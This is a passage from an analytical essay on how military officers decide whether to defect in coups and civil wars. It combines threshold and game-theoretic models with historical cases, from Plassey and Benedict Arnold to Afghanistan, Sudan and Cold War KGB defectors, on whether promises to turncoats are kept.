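Now suppose the second commander waits for two others to defect instead of one. The first commander still switches, but nobody else is willing to follow a single defector, so the incumbent probably arrests him. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of defectors has fallen from ten to one.

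A false report could restart the process. If the others hear that two commanders have switched, both of those waiting for two will switch. Three will then have actually switched, which is enough for the next commander, and the remaining six will follow. A broadcast can therefore cause the defections it announces. A false report that the first commander has surrendered could stop the process.

An officer's trust in the challenger also affects his threshold. Suppose his payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, and he thinks each commander on the challenger's side, himself included, adds 10 percentage points to its chance of winning. He will then wait for six others to defect if he fully trusts the promise, seven if he thinks the challenger is as likely to cheat as to pay, and all nine if he is sure it will cheat. If he had a safe way out, he would wait for only five, even if he put the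 chance of payment at one half.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others have joined in. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, so everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, only one person riots. He imagines newspapers describing the first group as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the groups differ only in one person's threshold.

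An army's commanders may all stay put even though all are willing to leave, so their failure to defect is weak evidence of loyalty. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) reaches a similar result with a model in which officers learn from a regime's survival. Once the regime has outlasted an early threat, everyone knows that it is fairly strong. Officers may then not rebel however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to do nothing. Mass defection is equally weak evidence that everyone who left had lost faith in the incumbent. In Afghanistan in 2021, for example, forces that had fought for years gave way within weeks.

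Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, and this can make large groups more predictable. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds averaged 25. When everyone followed his threshold exactly, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everybody and the rest failed. When people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, the cascades reached everyone within 25 rounds, because somebody always moved early by chance and so met the next person's threshold.

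Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before, because they have fewer chances for a useful accident. A few senior commanders who must decide in one night are more like these small groups than the large ones. The simulated people could also change their minds and withdraw, but a commander who has already arrested his superior cannot safely do so.

### Force, belief and grievance

Singh's statistical evidence is open to other explanations. He finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and he attributes this to senior officers being better able to convince others that the outcome is settled. Sutton replies that they may succeed simply because they command more force. Singh also uses a country's past coups as a sign of what officers expect from the next one. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz doubts this, because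 officers may blame earlier failures on the plotters' incompetence.

Rabinowitz also points to the attempted coup in Ghana in 1967, where loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. Singh says the coup nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the messages and confused senior officers. But it collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters.

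*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) used data on coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed. Capture may work partly through expectations, because a leader who is still free can show that the outcome is undecided. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup.

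Orbach, a historian, argues that Singh's sample begins too late and that ideology matters more than Singh allows. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. Many officers at first believed assurances that the whole army had joined the plot. After Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even supporters of the plot began to desert it. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered the army to put it down.

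These cases fit the coordination account better than they first appear to, because an officer in Tokyo who did not revere the emperor could still see that his colleagues would obey the emperor. But the colleagues' reverence was real, and the plotters could not have removed it quickly with any broadcast. So ideology can determine which claims about other officers are believable.

Koehler (2018), in *Going on the run*, found that soldiers in a civil war increasingly objected to continued service on moral grounds, but that fear for their own safety was a more effective trigger for desertion.

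*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) presents a model that combines what officers want with what they expect of one another. It measures an incumbent's strength, θ, as the share of potential participants who must join an attempt to remove the incumbent for it to succeed. Someone who joins a successful attempt gains b, someone who joins a failed one loses 1, and someone who stays out gets 0. Each person has nearly accurate private information about θ.

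Consider a person whose information leaves him just undecided. He cannot tell whether most of the others are slightly more or slightly less optimistic than he is, so he treats every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely. The attempt then has a chance of 1 − θ, and joining is just worthwhile when

(1 − θ)b = θ, or θ = b/(1 + b)

If an officer would gain as much from success as he would lose from failure (b = 1), the incumbent falls whenever half of the participants or fewer are enough to overthrow him. Now suppose officers think the challenger is as likely to break its word as to keep it, and that those it cheats would gain nothing. The expected gain falls to 0.5 and the limit to one third. An incumbent whom 40% of the army could overthrow would therefore fall if officers trusted the challenger but survive if they had these doubts. Doubt about *k*, the chance that the challenger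 keeps its word, also lowers *p*, because each officer knows that the others share that doubt.

Baker and colleagues applied the model to about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. They counted 839 country-years with a coup attempt, 376 of them successful. Regimes that fell had lasted 5.7 years on average, compared with 11.5 for those that survived an attempt. In their estimates, conditions such as economic performance have a clearer effect on how much people stand to gain from a coup than on whether the regime can withstand one, partly because only countries with coup attempts provide evidence about a regime's ability to withstand them. They do not claim to have identified causes, and note that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to this way of predicting coordination.

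### Going early or late

The first commander to switch helps the challenger most, because the others may follow him, but he also takes the greatest risk. By the time the ninth commander is ready to switch, the outcome is nearly certain and the challenger hardly needs him.

The table uses the same payoffs as before, with *k* at 0.5, and again gives the challenger a 10% chance for each commander on its side. The promised reward in the original example was 100.

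| Commander's place in the order | His estimate of *p* | Smallest promised reward that would move him |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 4,250 |
| Third | 0.3 | 1,050 |
| Fifth | 0.5 | 410 |
| Seventh | 0.7 | 136 |
| Ninth | 0.9 | None |

The challenger must make its largest promise to the first commander, and it would save the most by breaking that promise. If he realizes this and lowers *k* to 0.1, the reward he requires rises to 21,450. But he needs no reward if he expects the other nine to follow him at once, because his estimate of *p* is then close to 1.

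Fear of moving too late can help a challenger. In the model in *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026), the winners purge the losers, so undecided officers hurry to join before the outcome is clear. A challenger with a reputation for savagery therefore gains support, but only up to a point, since officers will not join a junta they fear too much. The incumbent faces a similar limit. Capozza argues that selective terror protects a regime, while indiscriminate terror helps to topple it. One likely reason is that officers have little to gain from obeying a ruler who may punish them anyway.

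Many officers try to avoid choosing a side by encouraging both. In Tokyo in 1936, the junior rebels had senior allies who had always been ambivalent. When the revolt stalled, these allies withdrew their support, and the soldiers under rebel command then deserted. By not committing, the senior officers had remained free to back either side, but they had also made the revolt more likely to fail.

### Public promises

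A challenger who broadcasts an offer to ten commanders can create what game theorists call common knowledge. Each commander knows that the others have heard the offer, and that they know he has heard it too. If the challenger writes to them separately, each knows only about his own offer. Singh says that Twitter spreads information well but privately, whereas broadcasts can give a large audience common knowledge within a short time.

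Defenders of a government can use the same effect. During Spain's 1981 coup attempt, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose it. Undecided officers could assume that their colleagues had seen him too. Singh credits the broadcast with defeating the coup.

A public offer also protects the people who receive it, since nobody can be blamed for hearing what the whole army heard. Bitner Villegas, the Venezuelan pilot, had no such protection once his private contact with an American agent became known. But answering a public offer is risky, because the incumbent has heard it too and can watch for anyone who responds or demand that commanders declare their loyalty on camera. Any Iranian officer who acted on President Trump's appeals in 2026 ran this risk.

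A challenger can make its offer in public and take the replies in secret. The officers who reply are safer, but their colleagues cannot see how many have replied. In the example of the ten commanders, the second will not defect unless he learns that the first has. The challenger can announce that many have replied secretly, but it could make the same claim if few had.

### Standing aside

An officer who expects the incumbent to fall may not need to join anyone. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), the political scientist Jack Paine starts from the familiar problem that a dictator needs a competent army to defend him against outsiders, but such an army is also better able to overthrow him. Paine adds that soldiers can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by declining to defend the ruler against a popular uprising and letting the outsiders win.

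Competent armies often survive a change of regime because a new government also needs defending, so their officers have less reason to fight for the old ruler. An army filled with his relatives and favourites may fight harder, since its officers have no future without him.

To extend the earlier example, suppose an officer who keeps his men in barracks gets 20 if the challenger wins, because he keeps his career, and −20 if the incumbent survives and passes him over for promotion. Standing aside is better for him than active loyalty once *p* exceeds 0.43. If *k* is 0.5, it is also better than switching until *p* reaches 0.97. Even an officer who trusts the challenger completely would prefer standing aside to switching until *p* reached 0.69. An officer who stands aside doesn't need a reward, and he relies more on the new government's need for an army than on its promises.

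That need can disappear. South Korea's army stood aside when protests brought down President Syngman Rhee in 1960 and was strong enough to take power itself the following year. East Germany's army also stayed in its barracks in 1989, but reunification abolished it within a year. If the challenger intends to dismantle the army, the officer's 20 becomes a loss, and standing aside may be no better than fighting.

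Officers can sometimes protect their position during a transition by bargaining over the new rules while civilians still need them. Benin's army supported the national conference of 1990, and Neu describes how its representatives took part and used their influence to shape some of the resolutions in the army's favour.

### Who hears from whom

The ten commanders in the example could all see one another's choices. Suppose instead that they serve in two garrisons of five, and each sees only what happens in his own. If the five with the lowest thresholds are together, all five switch while the other garrison stays loyal, which might start a civil war. If the thresholds alternate, with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one garrison and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in the other, only one commander switches. The number of defections among the same ten men can therefore be ten, five or one, depending on who can see whom.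 Rulers may benefit from dividing their forces and keeping them apart.

*From disaffection to desertion* (Koehler 2016), which draws on extensive fieldwork on the Syrian war, concludes that desertion is best understood as something soldiers coordinate with people they are close to. Soldiers already had opinions about whether the risk was worthwhile, but their networks persuaded them to act. What passed between close contacts mattered more than the ties themselves, and being able to interpret information mattered more than having it. For example, a brother who has lost faith in the government may help a soldier leave, while an equally close brother who still supports it may persuade him to stay.

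Hundman and Parkinson, who study disobedience by officers, likewise stress that an officer may have obligations to people outside the chain of command, such as relatives, old classmates or his home community. These obligations often conflict with his orders, so an organisation chart would give a challenger a poor idea of who will follow whom.

Syria also shows that an army can survive many individual departures. Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler (2015), in *For Money or Liberty?*, report that deserters contributed to the armed rebellion that emerged from early autumn 2011, but their departure did not critically weaken the regime's forces. This may be because close ties help soldiers desert together mainly in small groups. When a soldier deserts with two trusted friends, strangers in the next battalion have little reason to think their own comrades will follow.

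## How have turncoats been treated, and what do others learn from it?

An officer cannot observe *k*, the chance that a challenger will keep its word once it has won, but he can find out what happened to earlier defectors. Recruiters know this, and some have paid a defector mainly to encourage others to defect. How much an officer can learn from these cases depends on whether he can see both what the recruiter promised and what it delivered.

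### Two treaties in Bengal

In 1757 the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, set out to replace Siraj-ud-Daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal. Its commander, Robert Clive, had a small force and needed some of the nawab's generals to hold back in battle. Accounts differ about who made the first approach. According to the National Army Museum, Clive and the Jagat Seths, a banking family who feared for their wealth, secretly offered to make the army commander Mir Jafar nawab if Siraj lost. According to *Clive Establishes British Supremacy in India* (Arbuthnot, 2016), an extract from an 1899 biography, Mir Jafar made the first approach and asked for the throne in return.

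Omichund, a Calcutta merchant, acted as a go-between and threatened to expose the plot unless the treaty with Mir Jafar guaranteed him a fortune. He insisted on seeing the clause in writing. Clive prepared two treaties, a real one on white paper that left Omichund out and a false one on red paper that included his clause. Admiral Watson refused to sign the false treaty, so Clive's side added his signature. After the victory, they told Omichund he would get nothing. Clive later told a parliamentary committee that he would do the same again.

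The written promise was useless to Omichund because the only people who could enforce it were those cheating him. According to *Indian Antiquary Vol 47*, he seems to have heard a hint of the fraud some weeks before the battle, while talking to another of the nawab's officers. But he could hardly complain to the nawab without admitting his own part in the plot.

Mir Jafar could have seen the fraud before he signed. On 3 June his confidential agent received copies of both treaties to show him. Two days later William Watts, the Company's representative, entered his palace hidden in a covered litter, and Mir Jafar signed the real treaty there. If he had looked at the copies, he signed knowing that his new partners would forge a treaty to cheat an accomplice. He may have reasoned that the Company needed Omichund's silence for only a few weeks but would still need a cooperative nawab after the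 battle.

If so, he was right for about three years. On 23 June his troops stood by while the Company won the battle of Plassey, and within days Clive made him nawab. In return, Mir Jafar restored all the Company's former privileges in Bengal, on terms that Arbuthnot calls exceedingly favourable, and promised it enormous payments. He could not keep up the payments, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim.

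Mir Qasim had seen how the Company treated a nawab it no longer wanted. He moved his capital farther from Calcutta and built up his own army. When the two sides went to war in 1763, the Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne, where he stayed until he died in 1765. Within six years, the Company had given Mir Jafar the throne as a reward, taken it away and given it back as its needs changed.

### Paid but not trusted

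The British commanders in America dealt more honestly with Benedict Arnold, an American general in the War of Independence who offered them his services in May 1779. John André, an aide to the commander in chief, Sir Henry Clinton, assured him of an ample reward and gave him the code name "Monk". Clements Library's *Terms of Betrayal* traces the name to the general who turned against Parliament and restored the monarchy in 1660. Charles II made that general a duke, so Arnold could take the name as a hint that a well-timed change of sides might be richly rewarded.

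The two sides bargained for more than a year. In a letter that appears in Journal of the American Revolution's *For Sale* (2014), André suggested that Arnold take a command and let the British surprise it. The British would pay "twice as many thousand Guineas" for the loss of 5,000 to 6,000 men, or about two guineas a man. In July 1780 Arnold offered them West Point, the fortress that controlled the Hudson River, for £20,000. Messages travelled so slowly that he did not learn of Clinton's acceptance until 24 August, according to Clements Library's *Selling West Point*. Arnold also wanted £10,000 if the plan failed, but American Heritage's *Benedict Arnold* (2026) reports that Clinton would offer no more than £6,000.

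The plan failed when American soldiers captured André on 23 September with papers about the fort's defences, and Arnold fled to the British. Less than four weeks later Clinton paid him the £6,000, plus £315 for expenses. Clinton also refused to give Arnold up to save André, a favourite aide, whom the Americans hanged. His refusal gave other officers evidence that the British would protect a defector. The historian James Flexner, quoted in Daily Nutmeg's *End of Story*, wrote that Clinton came close to hating Arnold but honoured him "in order to encourage other rebel desertions".

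Britain kept paying Arnold and his family after the war, when it no longer had American generals to recruit. The king had given Arnold's wife, Peggy, a pension of £500 a year, which exceeded the original payment within 13 years. Each of her children received £80 a year. Arnold's three sons by his first marriage held army commissions with half pay for life, although the eldest was only twelve when he received his. Arnold drew a cavalry colonel's half pay of £225. In 1785 he claimed another £16,125 for his losses, but withdrew the claim the next year, saying that Clinton had already compensated him.

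Benedict Arnold never gained the standing he wanted. Junior British officers refused to serve in his regiment. Clinton let him lead only two raids, and for the first told him to consult two British colonels before attempting anything important. By Colonial Williamsburg's count, Arnold's American Legion attracted 212 men, including John Champe, a sergeant Washington had sent to kidnap him. In 1784 Arnold applied for a position with the East India Company. One of its directors replied that even successful traitors are "seldom greatly loved", and that one who had failed could not hope for employment.

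Loyalist newspapers celebrated Arnold's change of sides, but no wave of defections followed. American officers may have stayed for reasons other than fear that Clinton would cheat them. They could see that he had paid Arnold even though Arnold's plan had failed, but also that Arnold's new colleagues despised him. And after the British surrender at Yorktown in October 1781, few can have expected Britain to win.

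### Honoured, then disgraced

In 1644 a rebel army took Beijing, and China's Ming dynasty collapsed. Wu Sangui, the Ming general who held the pass at the eastern end of the Great Wall, let in the Manchus, a people from the northeast whose rulers had founded the Qing dynasty. The Qing regent had offered him a princely title, and he received it the same year. He went on to govern two southwestern provinces, where he chose his own officials and commanded an army that consumed a large part of the empire's revenue. Two other families of defectors held Guangdong and Fujian on similar terms. The court kept Wu's eldest son, who was married to a Qing princess, in Beijing as a hostage.

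Few defectors have ever received so much, and the Qing kept up the reward for 29 years. But the army that made Wu hard to cheat also made him a threat. In 1673 the three lords asked to retire, perhaps to test the young Kangxi Emperor, who accepted and ordered them to leave their provinces for Manchuria. Wu rebelled, and the other two families joined him. Wu appealed for a Ming restoration, but he had hunted down the last serious Ming claimant himself, and most Chinese generals in Qing service stayed loyal to the Qing. The emperor had Wu's son executed in 1674 and had crushed the revolt by 1681.

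It is hard to say who broke faith. The emperor could point out that the lords had asked to retire, but Wu could answer that without an army, he would have only the court's goodwill to protect him.

Most Ming officials who changed sides received government posts rather than provinces to rule. *The Early-Qing Discourse on Loyalty* (Chan, 2000) cites an early account in which about 4,000 scholar-officials in Beijing surrendered to the rebels in 1644 and 20 killed themselves. Many of those who surrendered later served the Qing, whose rulers described changing sides as obeying the will of Heaven. Song Quan, a Ming governor, rose within two years to grand secretary, one of the highest offices in the empire. The regent valued him so much that he refused him leave to mourn his mother.

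But according to *Confucian Image Politics*, a study of moral reputation in the period, even men as successful as Song had to keep defending themselves against charges of disloyalty from Ming loyalists and rivals at court. In his official account of his mother's life, Song attributed all his political decisions, including his change of allegiance, to her influence.

Chan finds that people of the time were fairly forgiving, especially of officials who had surrendered to spare a town from massacre or who regretted serving the new dynasty. The court's attitude hardened once the conquest was complete, because it no longer needed Ming officials to defect and wanted its own to be loyal. In 1777 the Qianlong Emperor ordered official historians to compile the *Biographies of Twice-Serving Ministers*, which condemned Ming officials who had helped found his own dynasty.

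A later edict, in 1791, removed men who had passed the Ming examinations or trained for office but never held a Ming post. *On the Selection Criteria of the Qianlong Biographies of Twice-Serving Ministers* (Chan, 2013) identifies three men who did not fit the court's definition but whom the historians condemned anyway, partly because of the emperor's prejudice.

By then the turncoats were long dead, and many had enjoyed their careers to the end. For an official who cared about his family's name, though, the reward was worth less than it had seemed in 1644. He could hardly have foreseen this from the way the Qing treated defectors during the conquest. Once a challenger wins and becomes the incumbent, it has reason to make defection look shameful, even if it once depended on it.

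### Promises that someone else broke

Before invading Iraq in 2003, US forces used leaflets, broadcasts and e-mail to urge Iraqi soldiers not to fight. In *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke, a former White House official, and Robert Knake reconstruct the gist of a message that Iraqi officers received on their own defence ministry's network. It advised them to park their tanks and go home, and assured them that Iraq's forces would re-form after the regime changed. Many units dispersed. On 23 May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American civilian administrator, dissolved the army of some 385,000 men. He presumed that officers ranked colonel or above were senior members of Saddam Hussein's party, who had no right to severance pay or a pension, unless they could show otherwise.

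Bremer argued that the army had already dissolved itself, since its conscripts had left and looters had stripped its bases. This was partly true, but many soldiers had gone home because the Americans had asked them to. Bremer was therefore using the absence of officers who had stood aside as a reason to abolish their jobs.

Different people made and broke the promise. American commanders had appealed to the Iraqi officers, and a civilian administrator abolished their army. Colonel Paul Hughes, of the American staff in Baghdad, had been arranging payments with a group of Iraqi officers who had registered more than 100,000 soldiers. He learned of the dissolution from the news. After violent protests, the occupation authorities agreed in June to pay most former soldiers a monthly stipend. The whole country had already seen the army abolished, and some of the dismissed officers joined the insurgency.

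Libyan rebels said in 2011 that they meant to avoid this mistake. They welcomed officials who broke with Muammar Gaddafi and put his interior minister, General Abdel Fattah Younes, in command of their forces soon after he defected in February. In late July their council recalled him from the front for questioning, reportedly about contacts with Gaddafi's side. Gunmen killed him and two aides on 28 July. A rebel minister blamed members of an anti-Gaddafi Islamist brigade, but no court convicted anyone.

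The killing of the rebels' most prominent defector made news around the world, but others still defected. Abdessalam Jalloud, once Gaddafi's second in command, did so about three weeks later, when the rebels were closing in on Tripoli and looked almost certain to win.

Defectors who survived the war could still be barred from public office. In May 2013, while militiamen surrounded government ministries, Libya's elected parliament passed a ten-year ban for anyone who had held any of a long list of posts under Gaddafi. The law made no exception for those who had changed sides. The parliament's president, Mohamed Magariaf, had to resign because he had been Gaddafi's ambassador to India, even though he had defected in 1980 and spent three decades in opposition. A later parliament revoked the law in 2015.

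The council that welcomed Younes could not control the brigades fighting in its name, and most of the legislators of 2013 had never promised defectors anything. An officer estimating *k* therefore has to judge whether the man making the offer is honest, who else will hold power after the victory, and whether that man will be able to restrain them.

The Taliban had firmer, though not complete, control of their movement when they took Afghanistan in 2021. They had advanced partly through local deals, often with village elders as go-betweens, in which garrisons handed over their weapons and went home. Soldiers elsewhere could watch videos of men leaving unharmed, but also one from June 2021 in which Taliban fighters shot commandos who were trying to surrender. Two days after entering Kabul on 15 August, the Taliban announced a general amnesty for those who had served the old government.

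The UN mission in Afghanistan counted at least 800 human rights violations against former officials and soldiers between the Taliban takeover and the end of June 2023, including 218 killings and more than 424 arbitrary arrests and detentions. Almost half of the killings took place before the end of 2021. *"No Forgiveness for People Like You"* (2021), a report on the first months by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, found that Taliban forces had killed or abducted some men within days after they registered for letters meant to guarantee their safety.

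The Taliban leadership denied ordering reprisals, and personal revenge may explain some of them. But the leadership rarely punished those responsible, which gave local commanders little reason to respect the amnesty.

The old government claimed to have about 300,000 soldiers and police. If that figure were right, the 218 killings would be fewer than one for every thousand men. But many of those men existed only on the payroll, and the UN counted only the cases it could verify. The average also hides differences in risk. A village policeman who had made a deal through his elders was probably much safer than an intelligence officer whom the Taliban had been hunting for years.

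### Sudan's amnesty

Sudan's government has been seeking defections from the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that its army has been fighting since April 2023. Within days of the war's outbreak, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who leads the army, offered amnesty to fighters who left the RSF and said they could join the army. He renewed the offer in 2026.

Abu Aqla Keikel, a prominent commander on the RSF's side, accepted the offer to switch sides in October 2024. His move was crucial to the army's recapture of Khartoum the following year, according to ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026), an Associated Press report. But others could see that the RSF took revenge on villages in Gezira, Keikel's home state, and killed scores of civilians.

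Defections became common in 2026. Al-Nour Ahmed Adam and Ali Rizqallah, two senior commanders who had fought in Darfur, joined the army that spring. *Sudan says 21 RSF commanders, 270 fighters defect to army* (Abdel Rahim and Demir, 2026) describes a surrender in August that also brought in 37 combat vehicles. A border guard colonel publicly welcomed the newcomers and called on the rest of the RSF to follow them. In October the commander of a special operations group changed sides (Middle East Monitor, *Sudan's RSF special operations commander defects to army*, 2026). In November the RSF's director of counterintelligence defected, although he came from the same tribe as its leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo.

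A commander still with the RSF can see that the army has taken Keikel and the others into its ranks. Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) finds no sign that the authorities have investigated Keikel. So far, then, the army has kept its word to its best-known defectors. Others may have followed mainly for different reasons. In the Associated Press report that ABC News carried, Cameron Hudson, a former US official, argues that commanders are leaving to save themselves as the RSF's chances of regaining territory shrink. Alan Boswell of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, points to divisions within the RSF and to the resources behind the army's effort to lure commanders away.

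Many Sudanese do not want Burhan to honour this promise. Human Rights Watch wants the army to hold the defectors to account for their part in serious crimes. Its researcher Mohamed Osman said that such people "do not get a free pass if they switch sides" (ABP Live, *Sudan Conflict Intensifies Amid RSF Defections, UAE Rejects Allegations Of Arming Rebels*). The organisation could not establish whether the general amnesty covered the latest defectors. Badri (2026) warns in *New Uniforms, Same Record* that without reform of the security forces, the defections may reinforce a cycle of impunity.

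Burhan also cannot control what foreign courts and governments do. The International Criminal Court has had jurisdiction over crimes in Darfur since a UN Security Council referral in 2005, and the European Union imposed sanctions on Keikel in July 2025. If a court convicted one of these men, the victims would have some justice, but the next commander would have reason to doubt the amnesty. The army's good treatment of defectors also may not last. It needs them while it is still at war, so its conduct today is weak evidence of what it will do after a victory.

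### Recruiters who expect to recruit again

Most of these recruiters were dealing with one war or one conspiracy. An intelligence agency looks for defectors year after year, so it has more reason to protect its reputation. Suppose an agency owes a defector $1 million and expects to recruit ten more people, each worth $500,000 more to it than he costs. If news that it had cheated the defector would frighten off half of them, the agency would lose $2.5 million. Paying him is therefore in its interest only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. Secrecy protects defectors from the country they have left, but it also makes a broken promise less likely to be discovered.

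Even an agency that wants to pay a defector may mistreat him if it doesn't believe him. Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, contacted the CIA in 1962 and defected in early 1964. He told the Americans that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had assassinated President Kennedy a few months earlier. Some CIA officers found this suspiciously convenient. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had also warned them that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him.

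The CIA held Nosenko for more than three years from April 1964, mostly in solitary confinement and for part of the time in a cell it had built for him. He never confessed to being a plant. An internal review cleared him in 1968, and the CIA compensated him and employed him as a consultant. Some officers involved in the case still believed Moscow had sent him.

The details became public during the 1970s, especially when a congressional committee took evidence on the case in 1978. After that, any Soviet officer thinking of defecting could learn how the CIA had treated a man it later judged honest. Such an officer had to consider whether he could prove his sincerity as well as whether the Americans could prove theirs.

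Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer, defected in Rome on 1 August 1985 and gave information that exposed two former American intelligence employees who had sold secrets to Moscow. The CIA reportedly offered him about $1 million and a yearly income. He had wanted his defection kept secret, but newspapers reported it within weeks. He resented the guards who went everywhere with him, and a woman he had hoped to start a new life with turned him away. On 2 November he walked out of a Washington restaurant and went to the Soviet embassy, where he told reporters that the Americans had kidnapped and drugged him. A few days later he flew to Moscow.

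Some intelligence officers have suspected ever since that the defection was a ruse. If it was genuine, he left because the CIA failed to give him the privacy and companionship he needed, not because of money.

When Yurchenko returned, the KGB publicly accepted his kidnapping story and let him resume his career, so that other Soviet defectors might think they could safely go home. Valery Martynov, a KGB officer in Washington who was secretly helping the FBI, flew back as part of Yurchenko's escort. The KGB already knew about him, and it arrested him when he arrived and later executed him.

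After Yurchenko left, the CIA reorganised its resettlement work and tried to give each defector more consistent contact with one officer. At Senate subcommittee hearings in 1987, defectors described how the government had treated them. The Jamestown Foundation, a private organisation founded in 1984, was already helping some of them find work and publishers. One would expect a recruiter that cares about its reputation to make reforms like the CIA's, but the CIA made them after a failure it could not hide.

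Less public disputes can go differently. In *Tenet v. Doe*, a couple who had spied for the CIA in a former Soviet-bloc country alleged that the agency had promised to support them for life. The CIA had stopped their stipend when the husband was earning well and refused to resume it after he lost his job. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the couple could not sue, because courts will not hear claims that depend on a secret espionage agreement. The court did not decide whether the CIA had made the promise. The couple's complaint is known because they sued, using false names. Other former agents may have stayed silent for fear of exposing themselves.

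### How much the record can show

No study appears to give a general rate at which winners betray the people who defected to them. The closest are statistical studies of purges, which cover people who already held senior positions under a new ruler. To calculate a general rate, a researcher would need a list of promises, including secret ones, and the outcome of each.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often winners keep their promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winners have made 100 promises and broken 20. If historians record half of the betrayals but only one in twenty of the kept promises, they will record ten betrayals and four kept promises. A reader would conclude that winners break 71% of their promises, when the true figure is 20%. Histories of the Libyan war record the murder of General Younes, but a Ming magistrate who defected to the Qing and drew his salary until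 he retired may appear only in local records.

The bias can also run the other way. A defector who dies in a secret prison cannot report the betrayal, while a recruiter can advertise the defectors it has paid. If people hear about only one of the 20 betrayals but 24 of the 80 kept promises, winners will seem to cheat just 4% of the time. In the worked example of an officer's decision, with a reward of 100, an officer who believed the first record would change sides only if the challenger's chance of winning were above 0.82, compared with 0.61 for one who believed the second.

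It also matters when a recruiter paid. Suppose an officer thinks a challenger is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable challenger always pays. An opportunistic one pays 90% of the time during the war, when it still needs recruits, but only 30% of the time afterwards. If the officer sees the challenger pay five defectors during the war, his confidence that it is reliable rises only from 50% to 63%. If he instead sees it pay a single defector after the war, his confidence rises to 77%.

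Britain's pensions to the Arnolds are therefore better evidence of its reliability than the £6,000 Clinton paid in 1780, when he was hoping to attract more generals. For the same reason, other commanders cannot yet learn much from the Sudanese army's welcome for Keikel.

An actor's past treatment of turncoats is most informative when the same actor faces the same incentives again. An American officer considering an offer from Clinton in early 1781 could learn a good deal from Arnold's treatment, since the commander, the war and the need for defectors were all unchanged. Mir Jafar could learn much less about his future from the Company's decision to make him nawab, because it had no other candidate in place at the time. An intelligence agency's record may be less continuous than it seems, since the CIA jailed Nosenko and later compensated him.

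A rebel movement that has never held power has no post-war record. Even an officer who knows how it has treated every defector so far has not seen how it treats someone it no longer needs.

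## What has made promises to defectors hold?

An officer who can learn little from a challenger's record can still look for an arrangement that would make the challenger keep its word. Some arrangements reduce how much the challenger has to promise. Others let the defector or an outsider punish a challenger that breaks its promises.

### Payment and safety in advance

A challenger can hand over the money, or move the officer's family abroad, before the officer takes any risk. The officer then doesn't have to trust the challenger for that part of the bargain. But the challenger has to trust the officer, who may keep the money and do nothing, or report the approach to his superiors.

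Paying an officer in advance also gives him no reason to act, because he keeps the money whatever he does. In the worked example of an officer's decision, a man who thought the challenger as likely to cheat as to pay would switch sides for a promised 100 if the challenger's chance of winning was above 0.74. If the 100 were already in his foreign bank account, that chance would have to be above 0.87, the same as if he had been offered nothing. The advance may still move him if he feels bound by it, or if he fears that the challenger will expose him for taking it. A third party could hold the money in escrow until he acts, but both sides would have to trust the third party.

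Safety works differently, because an escape route changes what happens to a defector if the challenger loses. In the example, it lowered the chance of the challenger winning that he needed to 0.51, but only on the assumption that he could use the route after defecting and not before. If he can leave whenever he likes, and a quiet life abroad is worth 0 to him, he will leave when the challenger's chance of winning is between 0.40 and 0.67, and switch sides only when it is higher. A route that opened only after he defected would help the challenger more, but he would have to trust the challenger to open it.

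Negotiators have sometimes given both sides a way out that did not depend on the other's goodwill. In 1979 the Lancaster House Agreement ended the war in Rhodesia, which became Zimbabwe. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Barbara Walter, 1997) describes how the agreement placed many of the guerrillas' assembly camps near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so that they could flee if the Rhodesian army attacked. White settlers could keep their British citizenship.

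The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), suggests dividing a bargain into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second may prefer to cheat, so neither wants to pay first. If they take turns sending small sums, neither risks more than one small payment at a time, and each has a reason to protect the trust they have built. An officer could trade information for money in the same way.

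This method works only if the act can be divided into steps. Bitner Villegas, the Venezuelan pilot, could not have delivered Nicolás Maduro in stages. Every step also gives the incumbent another chance to catch the officer. If each exchange carries a 5% risk of discovery, ten exchanges carry a risk of about 40%. And if both sides know which exchange will be the last, whoever acts second in it can break their promise without losing any later exchange.

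Sometimes the challenger cannot see whether the officer has done his part. Schelling compares this to buying a vote in a secret election, where the buyer cannot check the ballot and may have to make payment depend on whether his candidate wins. A challenger who wants a group of officers to stand aside could likewise promise to pay them if the capital falls. But an officer who ignored the bargain would collect along with the rest, and one who honoured it would get nothing if the others fought and held the capital. Schelling notes that a secret ballot also protects voters from coercion, and a challenger similarly can't easily punish an officer for something it can't see.

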